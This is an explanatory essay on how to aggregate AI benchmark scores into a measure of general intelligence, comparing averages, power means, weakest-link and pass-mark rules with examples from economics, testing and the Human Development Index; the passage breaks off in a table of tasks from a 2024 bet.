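A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.2, a model 10 points more able should score 88%, and one 10 points less able 12%. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Models therefore don't all have to take the same tests, which is useful because developers choose which results to publish. A benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for a model has little effect on the model's estimated ability, because the expected score barely changes with ability in that range.

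The method is also compensatory. If a model does better than expected on one benchmark and worse on another, its estimated ability falls between what each result would suggest alone. The formula treats both results as deviations from one underlying level, so it cannot represent a model as excellent at mathematics but poor at operating a computer. This simplification is reasonable for models with similar profiles.

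AlphaFold could not get a meaningful place on either index, because it cannot attempt most of the benchmarks. Adding a protein benchmark to Epoch's method would probably not help it much. Scores on that benchmark would hardly rise with the models' general ability, so the fitted curve would be nearly flat and would provide little information about any system's θ. If the benchmark were added to a plain average, AlphaFold would have one good score and zeros on the benchmarks it cannot attempt. Both indexes can rank language models, but neither sets a human level at which a system counts as AGI, so they cannot be used to determine whether a model has reached it.

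### Can one ability do another's work?

In a weighted mean, a high mathematics score can offset a low memory score, even if mathematical ability doesn't help the system remember. Sometimes, though, a system does use one ability in place of another. *A Definition of AGI* calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they make AI look more general than it is.

Its main example is long context. A language model can work with a limited amount of text at a time, its *context window*, and developers can put a whole codebase or weeks of correspondence into a large one so that the model seems to remember them. This works well for many purposes within a single session, but the paper objects that it is inefficient, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down when a task builds up context over days or weeks. An assistant that took in 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words)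 a day would fill a window of a million tokens in five days. The paper suggests a more lasting form of memory, a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

The second example is searching for documents instead of recalling facts. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5, without internet access, gave false answers to more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. Search can prevent many such errors about public facts. According to the paper, search does not give the system a record of its own experiences that it can keep updating, such as what a user said last Tuesday.

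Khoja and Hiscott describe a case in which strength in language makes up for poor vision less than it seems to. Top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles in words instead of images, but somebody else has already looked at the images and described them.

The AGI score's memory tests rule out most such workarounds by starting a new session and switching off external tools. A critic could reply that people keep diaries and look things up, and that a user who gets the right answer has no reason to care how the system found it. Morris and colleagues could reasonably agree, since they judge systems only by what they can do. It is also odd that the AGI score's rules stop a system from using its long context to pass a memory test, a workaround that might be useful to somebody, but let it offset a zero for memory with points for transcribing speech, which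 does nothing for its memory.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much depends on retaining information, at least over short periods. The benchmark, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes the model choosing which strategy notes to carry forward, including rules, coordinates and unfinished plans.

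Astra's skill at working out rules was the same in both runs, but it was worth much more when the model could keep what it had worked out. That kind of dependence breaks Keeney and Raiffa's condition. Keeping notes for the length of a game is also close to what long context already does well. The games don't test whether such notes could support a month of office work.

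## Rules that let the weakest domain limit the score

In a weighted average, losing ten points in a domain lowers the total by the same amount whether the starting score was high or low. Someone who thinks a drop from 10 to 0 is worse than an equal drop from a high score needs a rule that gives low scores more influence. One family of such rules has a single adjustable number, so a tester can move gradually from the plain average to the lowest score and see where a ranking changes.

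### From the average to the lowest score

The *power mean* of n scores with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The tester raises every score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root to return to the original scale. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it is the *harmonic mean*, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result. A score of 10 adds as much to that average as ten scores of 100, so a single low score can outweigh many high ones. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Exponents above 1 give more weight to the highest scores.

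These are the power means of the three invented systems, with every score capped at 100:

| Exponent p | Uneven system | Even assistant | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 74 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 40 | 4 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 57 | 40 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 34 | 40 | 0 |
| −5 | 14 | 40 | 0 |
| Minus infinity (lowest score) | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The even assistant scores 40 under every rule because all its domain scores are the same. The uneven system scores higher from the arithmetic mean down to about p = −0.7, and lower under stricter rules. That crossing point depends heavily on the uneven system's memory score. If it were 13 instead of 10, the uneven system would still lead narrowly at p = −1.

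The specialist scores zero at p = 0, because a product with a zero in it is zero, and at any lower p, however good it is at protein structure. A low exponent therefore partly acts as a cap by limiting how much one very high score can raise the total. With its uncapped score of 500 in protein structure, the specialist beats the even assistant only if p is above about 0.64.

The exponent also sets how much a gain in one domain can offset a loss in another. For small changes, one point in domain i is worth (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p) points in domain j. For the uneven system, which scores 10 in memory and 60 in operating a computer, a point of memory is worth 1 point of computer use at p = 1, 6 points at p = 0 and 36 points at p = −1.

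A low exponent penalizes poor memory, but it cannot make the value of planning depend on memory, as the earlier example of the manager requires. She preferred the better planner if her candidates remembered things overnight, and the faster worker if they did not. Any power mean with a finite exponent ranks systems by a sum of transformed scores, so two candidates with the same non-zero memory score keep their order whatever that score is. Ranking by the lowest score does not use such a sum, but it would rank the manager's two candidates equally in both cases.

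### Averaging over every degree of strictness

Since the choice of p can decide the ranking, Fares Fourati uses a range of values in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He computes the power mean for every p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and reports the curve's average height, which he calls the area under the curve (AUC). He argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", which means that no essential ability may be so low that it rules out being general. He rejects the arithmetic mean because it hides complete failures, and the lowest score because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. He also finds that the harmonic mean can fall close to zero on uneven profiles.

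He applies this to the ten domain scores that *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the earlier version in which GPT-5's total was 58%:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 7 | 24 |

Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean overstated progress. He also simulates a model labeled "GPT-6?", which is GPT-5 with long-term memory storage raised from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed. Its arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, to 61, but its AUC more than doubles, to about 55.

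On the invented systems, the AUC is about 56 for the uneven system, 40 for the even assistant and 3 for the specialist. This ranking still depends on where Fourati set the lower limit of p. If the range ran from −3 to 1, the uneven system would average just over 39 and fall behind the even assistant. He stopped at −1 because stricter rules produce scores near zero that are hard to use.

The AGI paper raises concerns about an amnesiac system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage. This system's arithmetic mean is 90, but its AUC is about 38, so AUC would rank it below a system with 40% in all ten domains. People who think other abilities don't count without memory may welcome that ranking, but a mathematician or a translator would choose the amnesiac system.

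Fourati's psychological argument is weaker than his engineering one. He takes the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests to mean that the abilities support each other. That may be true, and he also cites evidence that slow processing or a small working memory can hold back reasoning. But the same correlations are the usual reason for averaging, and clinicians work out an IQ by adding up scores on different tests, so an excellent vocabulary can make up for slow processing.

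### What a zero is worth

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so the geometric mean of its ten scores is zero. Fourati reports 16 because he replaces every zero with a *floor* of one millionth, which he describes as a constant that stops the calculation from collapsing. His formula applies the floor to scores out of 100, which would give 10 for GPT-5. The published 16 matches a floor of one millionth of the maximum score.

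The size of the floor makes a large difference:

| Floor, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| One in a million | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| One in a hundred | 39 | 9 | 36 |

The geometric mean of 16 therefore depends as much on the floor as on GPT-5's performance. The floor affects the AUC less, because it has little effect above p = 0, which is half of the AUC's range. But GPT-5 therefore gets nearly all of its 24 points from the exponents that let strengths make up for weaknesses.

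Fourati suggests that the floor can represent the smallest competence a test can detect. A test of 100 questions cannot detect competence below about 1%, which would justify a floor of 1%. He also calls 24 an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, partly because the scores within each domain fall when he combines them with geometric means. For example, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70% to 19% solely because it scored zero on adapting to changed rules, which carries a tenth of the domain's weight. With a floor of 1%, the domain's score is 48%.

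Some of these zeros, such as GPT-5's for visual reasoning, represent partial success that fell short of a pass mark. Rounding partial success down to zero lowers an arithmetic mean by a few points, but it can reduce a geometric mean to zero, however high the other scores are.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

As a check, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares the AUC with scores on harder tests. GPT-5's AUC of 24 is much closer than 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's visual puzzles, where GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 at high effort scored about 10%. GPT-4's AUC of 7 is close to its roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

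Two matches are weak evidence, and the geometric mean of 16, which depends heavily on the floor, is closer to 18% than the AUC is. The puzzle scores also change for reasons unrelated to balance. By late November 2025 the paper's appendix listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2, against 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions of the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. A developer can raise a puzzle score this much by improving a model's reasoning without giving it lasting memory, and the AUC would then barely change.

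Fourati also tries the method on 17 benchmarks that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, covering subjects from mathematics and coding to reading charts. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest curve at every p, with an AUC of 67%. The other models' scores produce a reversal like the one between the invented systems:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
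| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 36.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the arithmetic mean but behind it on the geometric and harmonic means. This is mostly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. Part of the gap comes from a trivial difference on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude scored 1.6. Raising GPT-5.1's score there to 1.6 would lift its harmonic mean from 10.8 to 14.2, although both models fail almost every problem.

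### When one failure spoils the job

The best argument for these rules comes from economics, and it concerns jobs more than minds. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. He models a product that takes n tasks to make. Leaving aside capital, its expected output is

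Y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the output per worker if everyone does everything perfectly. A worker's quality q is the average share of the product's full value that survives when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed 5% loss of its value. With ten tasks, the product keeps 90% of its value if each q is 0.99, but only 35% if each is 0.9.

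In Kremer's model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so halving the quality of two tasks cuts output by 75%, however good the other workers are. It also cuts the gain from improving any other worker by 75%. Quantity cannot make up for quality either, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

For a fixed list of tasks, ranking by this product gives the same order as ranking by the geometric mean, so the O-ring model supports p = 0 but no stricter rule. Suppose the capped scores of the invented systems were chances of success, and a job needed each of the five abilities once. The uneven system would finish it 6% of the time (1 × 1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.1), the even assistant 1% of the time and the specialist never. If the job needed memory three times instead of once, the even assistant would be ahead, at 0.16% against 0.06%. The ranking therefore depends on how often the work needs each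 ability, which a list of ten equally weighted faculties does not show.

Jobs of this kind are common. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the newsletter writer aleximas mentions a cook who follows most of a recipe, a drummer who is mostly on the beat, and a programmer whose code only partially works.

Some economists use a stricter rule. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate total output from the outputs Yᵢ of the individual tasks as

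Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. This is a power mean with p = (σ − 1)/σ, except that it adds up the tasks without dividing by their number. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1, which makes p negative. With σ = 0.5, tasks that produce 100 and 10 units give a total of 9.1. Raising the 100 to infinity raises the total only to 10, the output of the scarcer task.

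The ranking of the invented uneven system and the even assistant reverses where σ is about 0.58. Jones and Tonetti mention one estimate, by Young, of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital and labour replace each other. That would put p between −1.5 and −1, and the even assistant would win. But the estimate describes industries, and there is no obvious reason why memory and mathematics in one AI system should combine the way machines and workers do.

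Their historical evidence does suggest that weak links matter at the scale of an economy. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The paper is preliminary, and the two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

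Any single exponent is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, also uses one constant number for how human and AI labour combine, but calls this "quite simplified" and says the real pattern is likely to be richer and to change over time. The same probably holds for how abilities combine, since long context can make up for missing memory within a session but not over a month.

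### Test questions that need several abilities at once

Psychologists who design tests face the same problem in a single question. A word problem in arithmetic needs reading and calculation, and a pupil who cannot read it will not get credit for being able to add. In a *compensatory* model of such questions, the chance of a right answer depends on a weighted sum of the two abilities, so enough reading skill could in principle make up for not knowing how to add. A *noncompensatory* model gives each ability its own curve and multiplies them:

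P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a₁(θ₁ − d₁))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a₂(θ₂ − d₂)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the pupil's two abilities, d₁ and d₂ are the levels the question demands, and a₁ and a₂ measure how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A pupil whose abilities exactly match both levels answers correctly a quarter of the time. Perfect reading with the same arithmetic would raise that chance only to a half. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve, but with one ability for everything.

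A simpler version, the DINA model, treats each ability as something a pupil either has or lacks. If a pupil has every ability a question requires, they answer correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Otherwise they can only guess, and they succeed with probability g whether they lack one of the required abilities or all of them.

The guessing rate is a meaningful floor because it is the score expected from random answers. It is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, far above one in a million, but close to zero on a task such as proving a theorem.

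These models apply to questions, and applying them to a general rating takes a further step. They predict that a system without memory will fail questions that need memory, but not how common such questions are in the world. A tester could instead write tasks that need several abilities together and take an ordinary average of the system's scores on them. A weak domain would then lower the average in proportion to the number of tasks it made the system fail, and nobody would need to choose p.

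### Ways around a weak link

A weak ability limits the result only if nothing else can supply it. Kremer gives the example of McDonald's, which could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, so it arranged its own production. He adds that trade restrictions do so much harm because they stop firms from bypassing bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm can leave to people whatever its machines do badly.

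The O-ring argument can also favour AlphaFold when it is applied to a whole team. In an invented example, a research project has five steps, and the biologists succeed at four of them 90% of the time but at working out a protein's structure only 5% of the time, so the project succeeds about 3% of the time. If a specialist program does the structure step with 90% reliability, the project succeeds 59% of the time. An assistant with a 40% chance of getting the structure right would raise the project's success rate to only 26%, and using it on the other steps would make them worse. Whenever the rest of the team is strong, the most useful addition is good at the step the team does badly, and its other scores don't matter.

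Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, consider a similar case, where a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so the remaining bottlenecks become more valuable and pay can rise. They conclude that indices which add up the automation risk of separate tasks will overstate how many workers AI displaces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the order of tasks also matters, so the share of a job's steps that AI can do may be a misleading guide to AI's effect on the job.

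Checking also helps. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a mistake and stop before wasting more effort. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. If an AI system succeeds at a step one time in ten, but a program can easily check the result, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Proofs in Lean come close to this case. Remembering a client's instructions is different because the system can't detect that it has forgotten something.

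The weak-link argument also changes when someone wants to do damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links to delay the large economic gains from AI, but observes that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering could be enough for an attack on the financial system or a virology lab. If systems are ranked by danger, a poor memory score should not lower such a system's rank.

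### How the change worked for countries

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled between a lower and an upper bound. In 2010, the index switched from the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled numbers to their geometric mean (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*).

After the change, a country could no longer make up for short lives with high income at a constant rate. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion accepts that this relaxed an assumption of perfect substitutability. He objects that it also greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would probably not notice.

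In a geometric mean, the rate of exchange between two components depends on their ratio. If a country scores 0.4 for longevity and 0.1 for income, a loss of 0.04 in longevity lowers its overall score about as much as a loss of 0.01 in income. Under an arithmetic mean, equal losses in the two would lower the score equally, as they still do under the geometric mean for a country that scores 0.9 on both. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* expresses this trade-off as the extra income that would make up for one year less of life. It notes that the Human Development Reports had never discussed this figure explicitly, and that the 2010 changes lowered the value placed on a year of life, which critics already thought too low in poor countries.

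Zimbabwe, which then had the lowest HDI, is the extreme case. According to a post on the World Bank's blog, its income was very close to the lower bound of the scale, which greatly raised the weight on income and lowered the weight on longevity. The post argues that the bound was probably too high. This is another instance of the floor problem, in which the ranking of a very weak component depends on where someone chose to set zero.

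NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) compared the old and new formulas on the same data and found that the new one substantially reduced the scores of low-scoring countries, disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

The change has defenders. Ravallion preferred an index by Chakravarty, but *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that this index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI and less sensible rankings. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* reports that the competing methods rank countries similarly, and that where they differ, the 2010 HDI arguably fits its purpose better.

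That agreement is less reassuring for AI, because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, whereas Zimbabwe's income score was only close to zero. With a floor of one in a million, raising GPT-5's memory storage score to 1% lifts its geometric mean from 16 to 39. Full marks in all nine other domains would lift it only to 25. Few people would accept that trade-off if it were explicit, so Ravallion's objection applies here in a more extreme form.

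### The lowest of several noisy scores

The strictest rule, taking the lowest score, avoids the floor problem because a zero can stay a zero. Unlike an average, the lowest score does not change when a tester repeats a domain, so they cannot shift the ranking by listing algebra three times. Splitting a domain into parts with different scores can still lower the result, and adding a new domain can never raise it.

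Measurement error pushes the lowest score down too. Suppose a system's true score is 60 in each of ten domains, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The errors largely cancel in the mean of the ten scores, which would average 60 over repeated testing. The lowest score would average about 52, because it usually comes from the domain with the largest negative error, and positive errors in other domains don't offset it. With five domains the lowest score would average about 54, and with a hundred about 47.

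This bias falls mostly on balanced systems. With the same error, the even assistant's lowest score would average about 34 instead of 40. The uneven system's lowest score would stay close to 10, because its other scores are too far above it to come last by chance. Testing more often shrinks the error. Retesting only the domain that came last removes the bad luck in its first score, but the new score may overestimate the true lowest score, since another domain may really be weaker.

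Power means with exponents below 1 have a milder version of the same bias, but it can increase abruptly when a domain score is near zero. If the uneven system has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on a 20-question memory test, it will get every question wrong about one time in eight. Its geometric mean would then be zero, the same as the specialist's.

The lowest score also doesn't change when a developer improves a system outside its weakest domain. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of zero, so the rule ranks them equally, although GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every domain. If the list of domains includes long-term memory, both also tie with AlphaFold. A tester can break such ties with *leximin*, a rule that compares the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. This puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4, because GPT-4 had four zeros and GPT-5 had one. But the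 lowest score still decides whenever two systems' lowest scores differ, so a system that scored 1% in all ten domains would outrank GPT-5, which scored zero in memory.

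## Pass marks in every domain, or in most of them

Ranking by the lowest score rewards a system for being slightly less bad in its worst domain. A pass mark removes that reward. The tester decides what score is good enough in each domain and then looks only at which domains a system passes. If cᵢ is the pass mark in domain i and there are n domains, there are three ways to reach a verdict:

- A *conjunctive rule* requires a pass in every domain: xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for all i.
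- A *counting rule* requires a pass in at least k of the n domains.
- A *disjunctive rule* requires a pass in at least one domain.

The conjunctive rule is a counting rule with k = n, and the disjunctive rule is one with k = 1. The "most tasks" wording in the Levels of AGI table is a counting rule that doesn't specify k.

The terms come from psychology. In *A Theory of Data* (1964), Clyde Coombs presented conjunctive, disjunctive and compensatory rules as rival accounts of how a person's abilities combine in a task. In the same year, Robyn Dawes's *Social Selection Based on Multidimensional Criteria* studied institutions that admit people by their worst or best quality. Hillel Einhorn's *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making* (1970) studied individual judgment. Because a hard cut-off is awkward to fit to data, Einhorn approximated the conjunctive rule by raising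 each score to its own power and multiplying the results. That product ranks candidates exactly as a weighted geometric mean does, so Kremer's O-ring formula is close to a smoothed conjunctive rule.

On the three invented profiles, the choice of pass mark and k decides everything:

| Rule | Specialist | Even assistant | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 in all five domains | Fail | Pass | Fail |
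| At least 40 in four of five | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| At least 50 in four of five | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| At least 50 in all five | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| At least 200 in any one | Pass | Fail | Fail |

For each system, there is a rule under which only that system passes. The even assistant's result is the most sensitive to the pass mark, because all its scores are exactly 40. If the mark rose to 41, it would go from passing every domain to passing none.

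Unlike averages, pass marks work on ordinal scales and don't require the tester to decide how many points in memory a point in protein structure is worth. Taking the square root of every score reversed the order of the averages, but it doesn't change which systems pass if the tester also takes the square root of the pass mark. However, the tester has to defend a pass mark for every domain. The result of a counting rule also depends on how the domains are listed. If a tester lists memory three times, the uneven system passes four of seven domains instead of four of five. Duplicates don't affect a conjunctive rule or the lowest score.

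### What examiners have learned

Examining bodies have long had to choose among these rules and have not settled on one. Candidates for the American accountancy licence must score at least 75 in each of four papers, though they can keep a pass in one while they retake another. The Uniform Bar Examination for American lawyers adds up the scores from multiple-choice questions, essays and practical exercises into one total, so high marks elsewhere can make up for a weak essay. Dutch secondary schools combine the two approaches. Pupils in the academic streams need an average of at least 5.5 out of 10 in their national written exams, and may have no more than one 5 among Dutch, English and mathematics. The state of Georgia uses a counting rule for its gifted programmes, which pupils can enter by qualifying in three of four areas (mental ability, achievement, creativity and motivation).

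Matthew McBee, Scott Peters and Craig Waterman examined such selection rules in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (2014), partly by simulating Georgia's system. They found that the choice between "and", "or" and an average greatly changed how many pupils were selected, their average performance, and how mixed the group was.

Suppose a school admits pupils using two tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, and sets the pass mark on each at the level that a tenth of pupils reach. If pupils must pass both tests, 3.2% get in. If their average on the two (in standard deviations) must reach the same mark, 6.9% do. If passing either test is enough, 16.8% do, about five times as many as under the strictest rule.

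The rules also make different mistakes. Take five papers with a pass mark of 60 and a random error of 5 points (one standard deviation) in each. One candidate truly deserves 65 in every paper. Another deserves 80 in four papers and 50 in the fifth. Their chances of passing are:

| Rule | Deserves 65 throughout | Deserves 80 in four, 50 in one |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every paper | 42% | 2% |
| Pass every paper, one retake each | 88% | 4.5% |
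| Pass four of five | 82% | 100% |
| Average at least 60 | 99% | 100% |

The steady candidate's true ability is above the mark in every paper, so failing them is a mistake under any of these rules, and the conjunctive rule fails them more often than not. Whether passing the other candidate is a mistake depends on the job. It would be a mistake for a pilot whose 50 was in landing the aeroplane. Allowing retakes under the conjunctive rule more than doubles the steady candidate's chance of passing. It also doubles the other candidate's chance of a lucky pass in the bad paper, but that chance is very small to begin with.

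### Why near-certain passes add up to a likely failure

If an AI system has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing all ten. It would need a 99% chance on each test to pass all ten nine times out of ten. If the rule required only eight passes, a 95% chance on each test would be enough to meet it about 99% of the time.

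Under a disjunctive rule, which requires only one pass, luck helps a system instead of hurting it. A system with only a 5% chance of passing each test will pass at least one of the ten 40% of the time, and with a hundred tests it almost certainly will.

The 60% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is a weak assumption. A badly written instruction or a fault in the testing software can spoil several tests at once, and this clustering of failures raises the chance of passing every test above 60%. Testers can also run an AI system many times, which they can't do with a human candidate, and average the results to reduce the effect of luck. Reporting only the best of many runs, however, gives the system unlimited retakes.

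### Most people would fail

A conjunctive rule with the pass mark at the human median would fail most people, even though their abilities tend to rise and fall together. To estimate the share who pass, suppose ten abilities are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Each can then be written as

Xᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) ÷ √2

where G is common to all ten, Eᵢ belongs to ability i alone, and all eleven quantities are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. A person is above the median in all ten when G is larger than every one of −E₁, …, −E₁₀. That makes G the largest of eleven independent draws from one distribution, which has a probability of exactly 1/11.

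G is equally likely to take any place among the eleven draws, so a person is equally likely to be above the median in any number of the ten abilities, from zero to ten. Only one person in eleven is therefore above the median in all ten.

| Above the median in | Correlation 0.5 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 9% | 0.1% |
| At least eight | 27% | 5% |
| At least five | 55% | 62% |
| At least one | 91% | 99.9% |

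Real correlations vary, and some abilities on AGI lists, such as judging rhythm, probably have correlations below 0.5 with the rest. Weaker correlations would reduce the share to less than one in eleven.

Even with a low pass mark in each ability, many people fail to pass them all. If 95% of people reach the mark in each of ten abilities, and the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5, about 75% of people pass all ten.

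If "every cognitive task" in a definition of AGI means every task at the level of a typical person, then by this calculation ten people in eleven lack general intelligence. The same problem arises for Burnell and colleagues' view that a single lagging faculty is decisive. A defender can reply that the system should be compared with a group of people, because a company that wants to replace its whole staff needs a system with all their skills, even if no single employee has them all. That is a reasonable standard, but it concerns replacing an organisation, and the definition should make that clear.

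A counting rule is the obvious compromise, and economists have worked one out in detail. Sabina Alkire and James Foster published a method in 2011, in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, that the United Nations uses to measure poverty. It has two sets of cut-offs. One decides whether a household is deprived in each of ten indicators, such as schooling, nutrition and electricity. The other decides how much deprivation makes the household poor: the indicators carry weights that add up to 1, and the household counts as poor if the weights of its deprivations reach one third. The index is then

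share of people who are poor × average share of deprivations among the poor

Because of the second factor, the index gets worse when a household that is already poor loses its electricity, a change that a plain count of poor people would miss.

Applied to AI, the method would report how many domains a failing system fails as well as the verdict. Its weights also let a critic of amnesiac systems make a memory failure disqualifying by itself, which an average could not do. Suppose memory carries a weight of one third, the other four domains share the rest, and a system is disqualified once the combined weight of its failed domains reaches one third. With a pass mark of 50, the uneven system is disqualified for its memory alone, whatever its score in mathematics. When the tester averaged capped scores, memory needed a weight above 62.5% before the uneven system ranked below the even assistant.

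### Hassabis's demand for everything at once

Among the heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis has stated most firmly that an AGI must pass in every domain, though he has not always set the same pass mark. In an interview partly reproduced in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he complained that models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, and wanted an AGI to show "consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He set a higher mark in remarks reported in Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*, saying that current models had some abilities at PhD level but that general intelligence meant "performing across the board at the PhD level".

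Hassabis gave an even stricter definition in January 2026, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him at Davos. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity and to invent a new genre of art as Picasso did (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He also included physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the measure, and guessed that such a system was five to ten years away.

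Under this definition, AlphaFold fails every domain except protein folding, and its success there may not count for much. Hassabis named AlphaFold's protein folding as an example of solving a given problem, which he ranked well below proposing a new theory.

No person would pass in every domain, or even in most. Einstein sets the mark in physics and Picasso in painting, and neither would have met the other's. When Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do all these things would be superintelligent, Hassabis answered that individual humans had done each of them, so the human brain's architecture allows them. He reserves the term "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

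That answer applies the definition to a kind of brain, but the definition is about a single system. An architecture can produce an Einstein in one case and a Picasso in another without producing one mind that has the abilities of both.

 

Taken literally, Hassabis's definition requires a single system to meet every pass mark, though each mark is set by a different person. If he means the architecture, the fair test is whether one design, trained in different ways, can reach each peak, which is a weaker requirement.

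His demand for consistency can fail a system even if genius is not required. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late November 2026, as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He reports that most of the feedback on it was negative. An average would let its success on hard problems offset the misunderstandings, but a rule that requires robust behaviour on every task would not.

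### Ten tasks, eight needed

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many tasks AI would be able to do. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of that year. The odds are ten to one, so Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000. The tasks don't include physical action.

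| Task | Condition that makes it hard |
|---|---|
| Follow a film it has not seen | Know when to laugh, and invent nothing in the summary |
| Read a new novel | Answer reliably about motives as well as plot |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, with no invented facts |
| Learn almost any new video game | Within minutes or hours, including original puzzles |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases |
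| Write over 10,000 lines of code | Free of bugs, from a non-expert's description |
| Write books | Pulitzer standard, in both fiction and non-fiction |
| Write screenplays | Oscar standard |
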